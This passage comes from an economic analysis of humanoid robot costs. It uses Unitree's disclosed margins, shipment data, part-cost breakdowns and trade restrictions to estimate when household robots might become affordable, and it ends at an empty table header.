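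At the May price, a cleaner in these cities costs about $7.30 an hour, so a household that can hire one has little reason to value a robot's work more highly. If a robot saved five hours a week, had no running costs and had to pay for itself in two and a half years, it would be worth at most about $4,700, compared with $12,350 in the American calculation. Chinese households may pay less for humanoids, however, because China makes most of them.

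The gap could be much wider where wages are low, because motors, magnets and chips don't become cheaper in proportion to local wages. If domestic help costs $2 an hour, five hours a week are worth about $43 a month. With running costs of $80 a month, even a free robot would cost more than the help it replaced. Cheaper repairs and remote operators would reduce those costs, but operators in low-wage countries could also work for households in rich ones. Low wages might then make robots more affordable in San Francisco while giving families in the operators' own countries little reason to buy one.

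## What robot prices and production costs have done so far

Whether households can afford robots depends partly on whether production costs fall as fast as the optimists expect. Few robot makers publish their costs, but Unitree had to disclose its accounts before it listed in Shanghai in August 2026. The accounts cover the period from before its first humanoid until it had sold several thousand, so they are the best test so far of whether Wright's law holds for these machines.

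### What Unitree's accounts show

Unitree sold its humanoids for an average of 593,400 yuan each in 2023 and 167,600 yuan in the first nine months of 2025. Over the same period, its gross margin on them fell from 87.7% to 62.9%. These figures are enough to work out what a robot cost to produce:

production cost = price × (1 − gross margin)

2023: 593,400 × (1 − 0.877) ≈ 73,000 yuan

2025: 167,600 × (1 − 0.629) ≈ 62,000 yuan

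China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) gives almost the same costs. They come to about $10,800 and $9,100 at 6.8 yuan to the dollar, roughly the rate in mid-2026. The price fell by 72% but the production cost fell by only 15%, so most of the price cut came out of Unitree's margin.

Later documents allow the same calculation for all of 2025. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) gives Unitree's total sales from 2023 to 2025 as 5,632 humanoids and 33,294 four-legged robots, the dog-like machines that the company made first. Subtracting the earlier years leaves about 5,200 humanoids and 23,000 four-legged robots for 2025. *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, 2026) gives the revenue for each type, and *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (郑, 2026) gives the margins for 2023 to 2025.

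| Robot and year | Units sold | Average price (yuan) | Gross margin | Production cost (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 87.7% | 73,200 |
| Humanoid, 2024 | 410 | 260,700 | 69.3% | 80,100 |
| Humanoid, 2025 | about 5,200 | 166,400 | 63.2% | 61,300 |
| Four-legged, 2022 | 2,403 | 38,600 | 42.4% | 22,300 |
| Four-legged, 2023 | 3,121 | 38,300 | 43.7% | 21,500 |
| Four-legged, 2024 | 7,136 | 32,300 | 51.7% | 15,600 |
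| Four-legged, 2025 | about 23,000 | 30,300 | 56.7% | 13,100 |

The average production cost of a humanoid rose in 2024, then fell by almost a quarter in 2025. The learning rate, which is the percentage fall in cost each time cumulative sales double, therefore depends heavily on the starting year. From 2023 to 2025, Unitree's cumulative humanoid sales doubled about ten times, and the production cost fell by less than 2% per doubling. Starting from 2024 instead gives about 7%. Using prices rather than production costs gives about 12%.

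None of these rates is reliable. Unitree sold only five humanoids in 2023, all full-size H1s, when hardly anyone else had a humanoid to sell. It charged about eight times what they cost to produce. In May 2024 it launched the G1, a smaller and cheaper model that soon made up most of its sales. Much of the later fall in average cost may come from making a smaller robot. If so, the figures overstate how much Unitree reduced its costs through experience.

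Other distortions work in the opposite direction. Cheng explains in *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?* that Unitree's humanoids share joint drives, batteries and software with its four-legged robots. By 2023 Unitree had made thousands of four-legged robots, so even its first humanoids contained parts it knew how to make cheaply, and it had less left to learn than a company starting from nothing. The robots' equipment also varies. Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 166,400 yuan in 2025, although the basic G1 cost 99,000, so many customers must have chosen better-equipped versions or larger models, which cost more to produce.

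### Better evidence from four-legged robots

Unitree's four-legged robots are a fairer test because the company sold thousands of them every year. The cost of making one fell from about 22,300 yuan ($3,300) in 2022 to 12,100 yuan ($1,800) in the first nine months of 2025, a drop of 46%. Unlike humanoids, they became more profitable as their prices fell, because Unitree cut its costs faster.

Counting only robots sold since 2022, these figures imply a learning rate of about 15%. Using data for all of 2025 lowers the estimate to about 13%, because including the last quarter raises the average cost to 13,100 yuan. The average price in that quarter was about 41,000 yuan, compared with 27,200 in the first nine months, so customers were probably buying more of the large industrial models. The true rate may be higher than either estimate, since counting robots sold before 2022 would reduce the number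 of doublings.

A 15% rate is respectable but lower than the 20% Todd assumes, and the difference compounds with each doubling. After ten doublings, his $100,000 robot would cost about $19,700 instead of $10,700.

Some of the savings came from learning to assemble robots more efficiently. Unitree's direct labour costs, divided by the number of robots it sold, fell from about 2,800 yuan per robot in 2024 to about 1,750 in the first nine months of 2025, even though humanoids made up a growing share of sales. But labour accounted for only 8% of production costs in 2025, while materials accounted for 80%. Further savings on labour therefore can't lower the price much, and most of any further price cut has to come from parts.

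Unitree may still be able to cut its costs a lot with better factories. According to its share prospectus (2026), all the machinery it owned at the end of 2025 had cost about 13 million yuan, less than $2 million and under 1% of that year's revenue. The company mostly assembles robots and hires other firms for routine work such as moulding plastic. It has reached its present costs without the expensive automated lines that car makers use.

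Unitree also keeps its costs down by designing its own motors, gearboxes and laser scanners, and by basing production on its sales plans, which limits unsold stock. Cheng quotes an industry insider who claims that Unitree makes four-legged robots for less than some rivals charge for comparable ones. Its costs therefore indicate what an unusually efficient maker can achieve, and a typical company's may be much higher.

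### Prices kept falling in 2026

This year Unitree cut the price of the basic G1 from 99,000 to 85,000 yuan, according to 差评's *宇树要上市了，它是怎么赚到钱的* (roughly, "How Unitree makes its money"; 2026). It also sells the smaller R1 in China from 26,900 yuan (just under $4,000). China Daily reports that Noetix Robotics launched a consumer humanoid, Bumi, for 9,998 yuan (about $1,500), and that Astribot sells an industrial model from 89,900 yuan. Leju Robotics reduced the average price of its humanoids by nearly 26% in 2025, to 308,100 yuan.

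Unitree no longer reports enough detail to calculate its production cost per humanoid, but its revenue and shipments give an upper limit on the average price. The research firm Counterpoint puts its humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 7,000. 甲子光年's *同样卖超10亿元，优必选和宇树的财务曲线为何反着来？* (2026) reports that Unitree's revenue from all products in that period was 1,152 million yuan. Even if all of it had come from humanoids, their average price would have been less than 165,000 yuan, slightly below the 2025 figure.

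Unitree also sells four-legged robots and components, so humanoids bring in only part of its revenue. If their share was 52%, as in 2025, their average price was about 85,000 yuan. At the company's overall gross margin of 56%, each would have cost about 37,500 yuan ($5,500) to produce. If their share was 75%, the cost would be about 54,000 yuan. Both figures are below the 61,300 yuan of 2025, though the cheaper R1 probably explains part of the drop. The estimates also assume that Unitree recorded most of its shipments as sales.

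Unitree's prices now seem to be falling faster than its costs again. Its gross margin fell from 58.4% in the first quarter of 2026 to 50.6% in the third, according to Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026). If unit costs had stayed the same, a price cut of about 16% would explain the whole decline. A shift towards less profitable products could have had the same effect.

Competition could reduce prices much further even if production costs did not fall. A humanoid that cost 61,300 yuan to produce would sell for 76,600 yuan at a gross margin of 20%, less than half of Unitree's average price in 2025. But a company can cut its margin like this only once, and Unitree needs the profit on its robots to help pay for its AI. Research and development took 19% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026) reports that most of the spending went on AI models,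 computing and researchers.

UBTECH kept 44.7% of its revenue after production costs in the first half of 2026. That is a fairly high gross margin, but it didn't cover the company's other operating expenses, leaving an operating loss of 279 million yuan.

### Estimates for the whole industry

Unitree's average cost is lower than the 100,000 yuan that Jiang Lei gave as the cost of a humanoid in 2026. The two figures are compatible because Jiang was describing humanoids in general, while Unitree mainly sells smaller ones and uses parts it already makes for other robots. Jiang's figure is probably the safer starting point for a robot that has to lift laundry baskets and carry a powerful computer.

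The market research company IDTechEx expects much higher prices. It forecasts that the average humanoid will sell for about $37,000 in 2030, down from $114,700 in 2024, a fall of 17% a year, according to EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*. Spread over five years, $37,000 comes to $617 a month before upkeep, computing or human help.

Unitree's average price in 2025 was about $24,500, already below IDTechEx's forecast for 2030. The comparison is a little unfair, because IDTechEx expects most demand to come from car factories, which may need larger and more durable robots, and expects homes to remain a small market until at least 2036. Still, the forecast is a poor guide to what a small household humanoid will cost.

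### How many humanoids companies make

China Daily reports that the data provider GGII counted 14,400 humanoids shipped in China in 2025, close to Denain and Rivière's worldwide estimate of 16,000. Counterpoint estimates that in the first half of 2026 the Chinese company AgiBot shipped about 9,700 humanoids, or more than 43% of the world total, and Unitree shipped about 31%. AgiBot's shipments and share imply a world total of roughly 22,500 for those six months, more than in all of 2025.

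This growth fits Denain and Rivière's finding that output was doubling every six months. At that pace, about 5,300 of the 16,000 robots of 2025 would fall in the first half of the year and 10,700 in the second. Output would then be about 21,300 in the first half of 2026 and 43,000 in the second, or about 65,000 for the year. GGII expects Chinese output alone to pass 100,000 and perhaps reach 200,000. Unless GGII is counting more kinds of robot, output in the second half would have to be at least three times that of the first.

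Counts of humanoid robots differ partly because companies and analysts record robots at different stages. Unitree built 3,701 humanoids in the first nine months of 2025 and sold 3,551. For the whole year, it reported shipping more than 5,500, while its sales come to about 5,200. A robot in a shop's warehouse may count as shipped before it counts as sold. Some analysts also include robots with a human upper body on wheels, which Unitree leaves out of its total. Counts also vary by whether they cover one country or the whole world.

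Sources differ most on production totals, which nobody has published precisely. Gasgoo estimates that Unitree has made 10,000 to 20,000 G1s since 2024. Wright's law predicts cost from the number of times cumulative output has doubled, so using the higher figure instead of the lower one changes the predicted cost by only a fifth at a 20% learning rate.

Tesla's output has also grown quickly. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, cites a report by The Information that Tesla made a few dozen Optimus robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August. Its managers wanted to exceed 1,000 a week by the end of the year. A rate of 1,000 a week would be 52,000 a year, more than three times the world's output of humanoid robots in 2025.

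In October Musk still called Tesla's Optimus manufacturing "early production", according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). He said most of the line, designed to make a million robots a year, was in place, but reaching full speed would take a year or longer. Tesla hasn't published what an Optimus costs to make, but the cost of each working robot is probably still high because the hands are fragile, some parts don't line up on the assembly line, and suppliers struggle to maintain quality at higher volumes.

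Tesla keeps most of these robots for testing, training and collecting data, and they are not the version it intends to sell. It can therefore gain manufacturing experience before it has customers for its robots, as long as its car business and investors pay for it, whereas other companies need to sell theirs.

### Who is buying

Laboratories and event organisers are the main customers so far. Counterpoint found that entertainment, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing took about 13% and warehouses about 5%, or only about 4,000 robots combined. At Unitree, research and education provided 73.6% of humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and industry only 9%. 杜 (2026) also reports, in *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降*, that Unitree's robots are not yet used in factories on a large scale.

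These customers have real uses for the robots. A laboratory can study walking with a robot that can't wash dishes, and a shopping centre can hire one just to dance. But the number of laboratories and shows is limited. A university may buy five humanoids and have no reason to buy another fifty, whereas a factory that saved money with five might want hundreds.

Chinese regulators question whether this demand will last. Z Finance cites a Reuters report from September 2026 that they had informally slowed some humanoid companies' plans to sell shares, partly because they were concerned about revenue that depends on government-backed projects. A large brokerage told another news service that it had received no such guidance. Unitree's five largest customers provided only 12% of its revenue in 2025, so it, at least, doesn't depend on one or two big buyers.

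A more worrying sign is that Unitree's inventory of parts and robots grew by 177% in the first nine months of 2026, to 1,019 million yuan. That was enough for about nine months at the third quarter's rate of sales. Gasgoo interprets the increase as preparation for future orders, which is plausible for a company whose revenue was growing by 70% a year. If the orders don't come, Unitree will have to cut prices or production.

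### Whether this demand can bring prices down to household levels

A rough calculation shows how many robots other customers would have to buy first. Companies have made about 40,000 humanoids, counting from the start of 2025 to mid-2026 and allowing for a few earlier ones. Suppose that each now costs $14,000 to produce, as Jiang estimates, and that all makers share one learning curve. The total number of robots needed to reach a given production cost is

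*N* = 40,000 × ($14,000 ÷ target cost)^(1/*b*)

where *b* is the constant in Wright's law, about 0.32 at a 20% learning rate and 0.23 at 15%.

| Selling price | Gross margin | Production cost | Robots needed at 20% learning | Robots needed at 15% learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 40% | $6,000 | 560,000 | 1.5 million |
| $5,000 | 20% | $4,000 | 2 million | 8.4 million |
| $5,000 | 40% | $3,000 | 4.8 million | 29 million |

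Laboratories and shows are very unlikely to buy half a million humanoids, let alone several million, but factories and warehouses might. IDTechEx predicts annual shipments of almost 1.8 million by 2036, mostly for making cars. If annual output grew at a steady rate from 65,000 in 2026 to that level, companies would have made about 6 million robots by then. The price would fall to $10,000 between 2030 and 2032. At a 40% margin, it would not fall to $5,000 until around 2036, and only if costs fell by 20% each time total output doubled. Altman Solon found that 69% of its respondents would pay no more than $5,000.

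The calculation probably overestimates how much each company learns, because companies that design their own motors and keep their methods secret don't learn from every robot their rivals make. A household robot may also need better hands than the average humanoid now has. However, Unitree's costs in 2026 suggest that an efficient company's costs are already well below $14,000, and a maker willing to sell a smaller robot could reach $5,000 much sooner. The R1 already costs less than that in China, though it can't do housework.

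Factory demand is the least certain part of the forecast. IDTechEx estimates that in 2026 a heavily used humanoid pays for itself in about six months, and a moderately used one in about fifteen. If many factories could count on such returns, they would be buying far more than 13% of a small market. IDTechEx warns that the estimate depends on how much useful work a robot does, and that humanoids still struggle with complex or variable tasks. *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (胡, 2026) reports that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, named cost, technology and customer acceptance as the limits on large-scale use. If Cotra is right that better AI would bring more orders, the price of the body depends partly on the controller.

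### Why Chinese prices may not reach other countries

If Chinese companies make the cheapest humanoids, American households may not be able to buy them. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve devices with radio equipment before they are sold in the United States, added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of security risks. *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears* (Constantin, 2026) describes China as the real target, but the rule applies to robots from any foreign country. Its definition of advanced robots is broad enough to include robot vacuums, according to *US Is Banning Foreign Robots* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

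The ban covers only new models. Unitree can keep selling robots that already have approval, but *A股“人形机器人第一股”上市在即，宇树科技相关概念股涨超6%* (胡, 2026) reports that the company has warned investors that later ones may need an exemption. This is a bad split for households, because the models Americans can still buy don't do housework, and a future Chinese robot that did could be kept out.

Before the import ban, Chinese robots did not cost much more in the United States than in China. The G1's American list price of $13,500 is about 8% higher than its current price in China. The R1 starts at $4,900 in the United States, nearly a quarter more than the cheapest version in China. The gap could become much wider. ChinaTechNews.com's *FCC Bans Import of Chinese-Made Humanoid Robots* (2026) puts China's share of the world humanoid market at 85% and notes that the ban may protect American makers from price competition.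 If those makers had produced only a tenth as many robots as their Chinese rivals, they would be 3.3 doublings behind in cumulative production. At a 20% learning rate, their robots would cost about twice as much to produce, even without any difference in wages.

Chinese makers depend less on American customers. Unitree earned only 13.3% of its revenue in the United States in 2025, down from 19.5% in 2024, so it can keep increasing its output without American sales.

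Tariffs raise a robot's price even where its import is allowed. A 25% tariff on a robot that costs the importer $4,000 would add about $1,670 to the selling price if the seller keeps a 40% gross margin. American tariffs on Chinese goods have changed repeatedly since 2025, so it is risky for a company to promise a low price years in advance.

Europe is more open. Unitree's largest customer in 2025 was a European company, which bought robots and parts worth 53 million yuan. But selling a robot to laboratories is easier than putting one in a home with children. In the European Union, a maker must show that its product meets safety law before attaching the CE mark and selling it. Showing this is harder for a two-legged robot, which may fall if an emergency stop cuts its power.

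Safety testing, like training, is mostly a fixed cost, so a large Chinese maker could easily absorb it. Stronger brakes, softer covers or extra sensors would be harder to absorb because they add to the cost of every robot.

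## Which parts of the body would have to become cheaper

Any large fall in the cost of a robot's body has to come mostly from its parts. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates what share of a humanoid's parts cost goes to each type of part. The last column applies those shares to the second generation of Tesla's Optimus, whose parts the investment bank Morgan Stanley valued at about $55,000.

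| Part | Share of parts cost | In a $55,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40 to 60% | $22,000 to $33,000 |
| Sensing | 10 to 20% | $5,500 to $11,000 |
| Computing and control | 10 to 15% | $5,500 to $8,250 |
| Frame | 5 to 10% | $2,750 to $5,500 |
| Battery | 5 to 10% | $2,750 to $5,500 |

Wiring, cooling and small items make up the rest. The table has no separate row for hands because analysts usually count their motors as actuators and their touch sensors as sensing. *The Economics of a Humanoid* (Cuofano, 2025) divides the same $55,000 by limb. The legs account for 38.6%, or about $21,200, and the two hands for 17.2%, or about $9,500.

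Unitree's average humanoid cost about $9,000 to produce in 2025, including assembly. That is less than the cost of Optimus's hands alone, though the two robots are very different.

Size explains part of the difference. The turning force a joint needs to hold a robot up grows with the robot's weight multiplied by the length of its limbs. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the consulting firm Roland Berger, compares an entry-level robot 120 to 140 centimetres tall and weighing 30 to 40 kilograms with an advanced one 165 to 180 centimetres tall and weighing 65 to 80 kilograms. At the middle of those ranges, the advanced robot is about 2.1 times as heavy and 1.3 times as tall, so its joints need about 2.7 times the turning force. Roland Berger expects joint actuators in 2035 to cost $4,000 for the advanced robot and $1,265 for the entry-level one, a ratio of 3.2.

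Small robots also do less. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* describes Unitree's cheapest models as having limited safety features and almost no carrying capacity. A household robot could be smaller than Optimus, but it would still have to lift a full laundry basket.

The rest of the gap depends on who makes the parts. A company that buys a finished gearbox pays for the supplier's profit as well as its costs. Unitree avoids much of that markup by designing its own motors and gearboxes, and it also buys in China. *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026), an investment newsletter, quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that a humanoid's parts cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them.

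### Motors and gears

The consultancy humanoid.guide (2026) calls a humanoid "a collection of actuators with a computer attached". Most of those actuators contain a brushless electric motor, in which copper coils surround a spinning part fitted with magnets. Electronics switch the current from coil to coil so that the magnetic field keeps pulling the magnets round. More current gives more turning force but also heats the coils, which limits how hard a small motor can work.

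Motors are among the easier parts to make cheaply. Carmakers, appliance makers and factories already buy them in huge numbers, and McKinsey sees little risk of a shortage. McKinsey places joint position sensors in a middle group. Other industries make plenty of them, but not all are fast and reliable enough to keep a two-legged robot balanced.

How much speed a reducer trades for turning force depends on its gear ratio, *N*:

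turning force at the joint = motor's turning force × *N* × efficiency

speed of the joint = motor speed ÷ *N*

Suppose a motor produces 1 newton-metre at 3,000 turns a minute. With a gear ratio of 100 and an efficiency of 80%, the joint makes half a turn a second and produces 80 newton-metres, twice as much as the strongest leg motors in the open-source Arcadian.

The cheapest common reducer is the planetary gearbox, in which a central gear drives several smaller gears around the inside of a toothed ring. Cars and power drills use the same arrangement, so many factories can make it. One set of gears usually gives a ratio between 3 and 10. The teeth need a little room to move past each other, which leaves play in the joint. If a shoulder has a tenth of a degree of play, a hand 60 centimetres away can be off by about a millimetre.

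A harmonic drive, also called a strain-wave gear, removes almost all of that play. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin steel cup with teeth on its outside. The plug stretches the cup so that its teeth press into a rigid ring at two opposite points. Because the ring has slightly more teeth than the cup, each turn of the motor shifts the cup by only the difference:

*N* = teeth on cup ÷ (teeth on ring − teeth on cup) = 200 ÷ (202 − 200) = 100

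One compact stage can therefore replace two or three planetary ones. But the cup bends every time the motor turns, so the maker needs tough steel and must cut tiny teeth very accurately. McKinsey says this takes special tooling, precise measuring equipment and lengthy testing before a customer will accept the part. A robot maker can't simply hire another factory, as it might for circuit boards.

Evidence Engineering estimates that Japan makes 60% of the world's precision harmonic drives and China 19%. In China, domestic drives sell for about 30% less than imports, though they don't yet match the best Japanese drives for precision or durability in heavy industrial use. This gap may matter less in a home, where the robot works fewer hours and a one-millimetre error rarely spoils a chore.

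In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre shaft rolls a disc with rounded lobes around the inside of a ring of pins. Several lobes share the load, so the gearbox tolerates shocks well. McKinsey thinks manufacturers could expand production of this type more easily because industry already uses it widely, but Roland Berger expects the versions for humanoids to need another one to three years of development.

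Robot makers can also avoid precision gears by using a larger motor with a low gear ratio, which helps the joint survive falls. When something pushes on the joint from outside, the gearing multiplies the motor's resistance to being turned by the square of the gear ratio. With a ratio of 100, the resistance is multiplied by 10,000, and a fall can break the gears. With a ratio of 10, it is multiplied by only 100, so the joint gives way and absorbs the blow. The larger motor needs more copper and magnets, so this design replaces a scarce gearbox with a greater dependence on rare earths.

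Some humanoids also use linear actuators, which push and pull in a straight line. The motor turns a threaded rod, and a nut moves along it. In a planetary roller screw, threaded rollers between the rod and the nut spread the load over many points of contact, so a slim actuator can move a heavy leg. McKinsey considers the supply of these screws even more precarious than that of harmonic drives. Only a few specialised companies make them, whereas the simpler ball screw has a large market in machine tools. A light household robot can avoid roller screws by using only rotating joints.

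Standardising actuators is one way to lower their cost, which Evidence Engineering now estimates at $500 to $2,000 for a complete unit. Patents by the robot maker Figure describe a robot with 42 actuators in only seven strengths, from 15 newton-metres in the wrist and head to 307 in the hips and knees. Each design is used six times per robot on average, so building a given number of robots requires six times as many of each design as it would if every joint were different. That adds about 2.6 doublings of cumulative output. If cost falls 20% with each doubling, the average actuator would cost 44% less. Another Figure patent describes a design that needs one fewer motor because the robot bends at the hips instead of the waist.

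Orders from carmakers don't help make the harder parts cheaper, and suppliers are reluctant to build production lines for robots that may not sell. According to McKinsey, parts stay expensive because volumes are low, and volumes stay low because parts are expensive. Some suppliers are going ahead anyway. McKinsey reports that one large car-parts company signed three agreements in five months to supply actuators for humanoids. Such a company knows how to make gears by the million, experience that robot startups lack.

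### Magnets and China's export controls

The strongest motors for their size use magnets of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is a rare earth, and makers often add small amounts of two scarcer ones, dysprosium and terbium, to keep the magnets strong when hot. This matters when a robot holds a heavy bag at arm's length, because its shoulder motor carries a large current without moving, which heats it. McKinsey estimates that China controls about 69% of rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing and refining.

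In April 2025 China began to require a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. This requirement, which held up Optimus, is still in force. In October 2025 China announced much wider rules, which added five more elements and covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, but it suspended them for a year under a deal between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump.

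The suspension was due to end on November 10, 2026. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended it on November 9, to January 10, 2027. Evidence Engineering had treated the November date as the point when robot production might stop again. But the suspension never covered the export licences required since April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Whatever happens in January, exporters still need those licences for the two elements that matter most in hot-running motors.

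Uncertainty about the supply of magnets affects the price of a household robot more than the cost of the magnets does. Suppose a robot needs 2 kilograms of magnets at $100 a kilogram. If that price doubled, the maker would spend another $200 per robot and, at a gross margin of 40%, charge about $333 more. A buyer of a $5,000 robot would notice the increase, but a buyer of a $20,000 one hardly would. Failing to get a licence for the magnets would be worse, because the maker can't finish a robot without the motors that use them and still has to pay the staff of an idle factory.

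Manufacturers can use less dysprosium or terbium through grain boundary diffusion, in which the metal seeps in along the boundaries between the magnet's crystals, where it helps most, instead of being mixed in throughout. Evidence Engineering says this cuts the amount needed by 50 to 70%. A synchronous reluctance motor needs no magnets at all. Its steel rotor is shaped to line up with a rotating magnetic field, so it turns as the field does. Such a motor is usually heavier for the same turning force, which is a drawback in an arm, but it could suit the wheels of a household robot.

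### Why hands cost so much

McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the body of Optimus and another 50 in its third-generation hands, so nearly two-thirds of the robot's actuators are in its hands. In 2025 Musk said that the hand and forearm were harder to develop than all the rest of the robot, according to iNews24's *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시* (2026), a Korean report on robot hands.

A motor for a finger contains much less copper and steel than one for a knee, but it isn't proportionally cheaper, because it still needs its own coils, magnets, gears, position sensor, drive electronics and cable, and the manufacturer has to assemble and test them all. A small motor also produces little turning force, so it needs a high gear ratio, and its tiny gear teeth have to bear the full force of the grip.

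Designers can free space in the hand by putting the motors in the forearm and pulling the fingers with cables, as tendons do in a human arm. Tesla and 1X have both done this. A lighter hand is easier to swing and stop, and Droids' *the forearm is the new hand inside* explains that this reduces the peak tension in the cables and the stress on the joints. However, the cables have to pass through a wrist that bends in two directions, and they must not rub or go slack as it moves. Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"* reports that NEO's hands have a pressure-sensing skin, which adds sensors and wiring to the same small space.

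The number of parts makes hands difficult to produce in volume too. If a pair of hands contains 50 actuators and every one has to work, the share of pairs that pass their test is

share that pass = *p*^50

where *p* is the share of actuators without a defect. At 99%, only about 61% of the pairs pass. At 99.9%, about 95% do. A quality level that would be fine for a machine with five motors means constant repairs for one with fifty.

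Tesla, for example, has struggled to make hands for its Optimus robots. Drew's *Why Hands Are a Handful for Tesla's Humanoid Robots* describes nearly complete robots that sat unused because they had no hands or forearms. Tesla then patented a hand with 25 actuators, but in April 2026 Musk said that the design "ultimately didn't work" and that Tesla had replaced it (quoted in Basenor's *Tesla Optimus Gen 3 Hand Patents Revealed*, 2026). The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports that the hands were still causing trouble when production rose over the summer.

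According to Lambert, an Optimus engineer said in October that the hand was one of the hardest pieces of hardware still to settle, along with custom gears whose reliability worried the company. Musk explained that fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant wear. A touch-sensing glove that a technician can swap quickly is a partial solution, because worn sensors can be replaced without replacing the hand (Tangermann (2026), in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*). Tesla eventually wants to build 20,000 robots a week and, with 50 actuators in each pair of hands, would need a million finger actuators every week.

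Chinese suppliers have meanwhile cut the price of hands by nearly half in a year, according to the Taiwanese report *靈巧手價格1年跌近5成 高階傳動元件仍難取代* (DIGITIMES, 2026), which says that Chinese companies release a new version about every three months. Prices of high-end gears and screws have held up despite the price war. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 2*, finds that hand suppliers are beginning to make profits while many robot makers lose money, so there may be room for further price cuts. Wang (2026), in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, points out that nobody has established whether the cheaper hands can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost.

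Forecasts differ on how far the cost of hands will fall. TrendForce, a research firm cited by iNews24, expects hands to make up 20 to 30% of a humanoid's hardware cost in the long run. It also forecasts sales of more than two million humanoids and a $6 billion market for dexterous hands in 2030, which together imply less than $3,000 per robot. Roland Berger is more optimistic and projects that in 2035 hands will cost $1,400 for an advanced humanoid, about 13% of its parts cost, and $333 for an entry-level one. Hands that cost $333 a pair are likely to be very simple.

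### Sensors, battery and frame

Sensors include some of the cheapest parts in a robot and some of the most expensive. Cameras are cheap because they are mass-produced for phones and cars, but force sensors have no such market. A six-axis force sensor, which fits in a wrist or ankle, contains a piece of metal that bends very slightly under load. Gauges on the metal measure the bending, and electronics use the measurements to calculate the pushes and twists in every direction. The maker must calibrate each sensor by loading it in many directions and recording the gauge readings. McKinsey says this work is still partly manual, so larger orders won't lower the price much until suppliers build more calibration equipment.

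Touch sensors have a different problem because no standard design exists. Many come from startups or research groups, and each robot maker adapts them to its own hand. Roland Berger thinks a hand would need more than 100 sensors to match human touch. The Singaporean company Sharpa borrows from the phone industry by putting a miniature camera in each fingertip of its hand, along with more than 1,000 touch-sensing points.

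Leaving out the force sensors, as Nori and Physical Intelligence have done, could save most of this money. Better AI may therefore reduce the cost of sensing more than that of any other part of the body.

Estimates for the battery differ by a factor of about ten. Live in the Future's *Tesla Needs 43 Optimus Robots to Match One Model S Battery* cites Morgan Stanley's figure of $300 for the 2.3-kilowatt-hour pack in Optimus, or about 0.5% of the parts cost. McKinsey's 5 to 10% would be at least $2,750. Perhaps McKinsey includes more of the casing, cooling and safety electronics, or assumes packs built in small batches. The lower figure is $130 per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for cells that car factories buy in bulk. It is the better guide to a robot in mass production.

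Doubling the running time would then cost only about $300 in cells, but the robot would need stronger motors to carry the extra weight. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) notes that China's suspended controls also cover some lithium-battery products and materials. But Korean and Japanese companies also make cells on a large scale, so robot makers have alternatives to Chinese suppliers that they lack for magnets.

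The frame is mostly aluminium, steel and plastic, and its price depends largely on whether the maker can cast or mould it. Some designs use PEEK, a light, strong plastic that Roland Berger says costs five to ten times as much as ordinary industrial plastics. A slow household robot can often use a heavier material instead.

The cost of wiring is harder to reduce. Roland Berger counts 30 to 50 or more cables running through moving joints, where they bend thousands of times and can interfere with one another electrically. Threading them by hand is awkward, and automating the task is harder still. McKinsey recommends sealing the motor, gears, sensor and electronics into one unit, so that each joint needs fewer connectors and brackets.

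Evidence Engineering says that assembling a humanoid takes 40 to 60 hours of manual work. At $25 an hour, that is $1,000 to $1,500 per robot, which is acceptable for a robot sold for $20,000 but would be a third to a half of the production cost of one sold for $5,000. Factories can use much less labour. A line that the Chinese companies Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision opened in March 2026 has 24 stages and finishes a robot every 30 minutes. If each stage has one worker, a robot takes 12 hours of labour, not counting the work done elsewhere to build its joints and hands. Unitree spent only about $260 per robot on direct labour in 2025, averaged over humanoids and simpler four-legged robots. The cost of assembly is therefore mainly a problem for companies in high-wage countries.

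### What a $20,000, $10,000 or $5,000 robot can spend on parts

At $500 each, 28 actuators cost $14,000. A maker that sells a robot for $5,000 at a 40% gross margin can spend $3,000 producing it. If materials are 80% of that cost, as at Unitree, the maker has $2,400 for all the parts. The actuators alone would cost almost six times that amount.

Suppose a third of the parts budget goes on joints and a tenth on hands, close to the shares in Roland Berger's projections for 2035. The maker could then afford the following:

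| Selling price | Budget for all parts | Each of 28 joints | Two hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $9,600 | $114 | $960 |
| $10,000 | $4,800 | $57 | $480 |
| $5,000 | $2,400 | $29 | $240 |

The next table shows how much the cost of each part would have to fall from what it is in a robot like the second-generation Optimus. Each joint starts at $500, the bottom of Evidence Engineering's range. The sensors and frame each start at the middle of McKinsey's range for their share of the robot's cost, and those shares stay the same as the robot gets cheaper.

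| Part | Cost now | Fall for a $20,000 robot | Fall for a $10,000 robot | Fall for a $5,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
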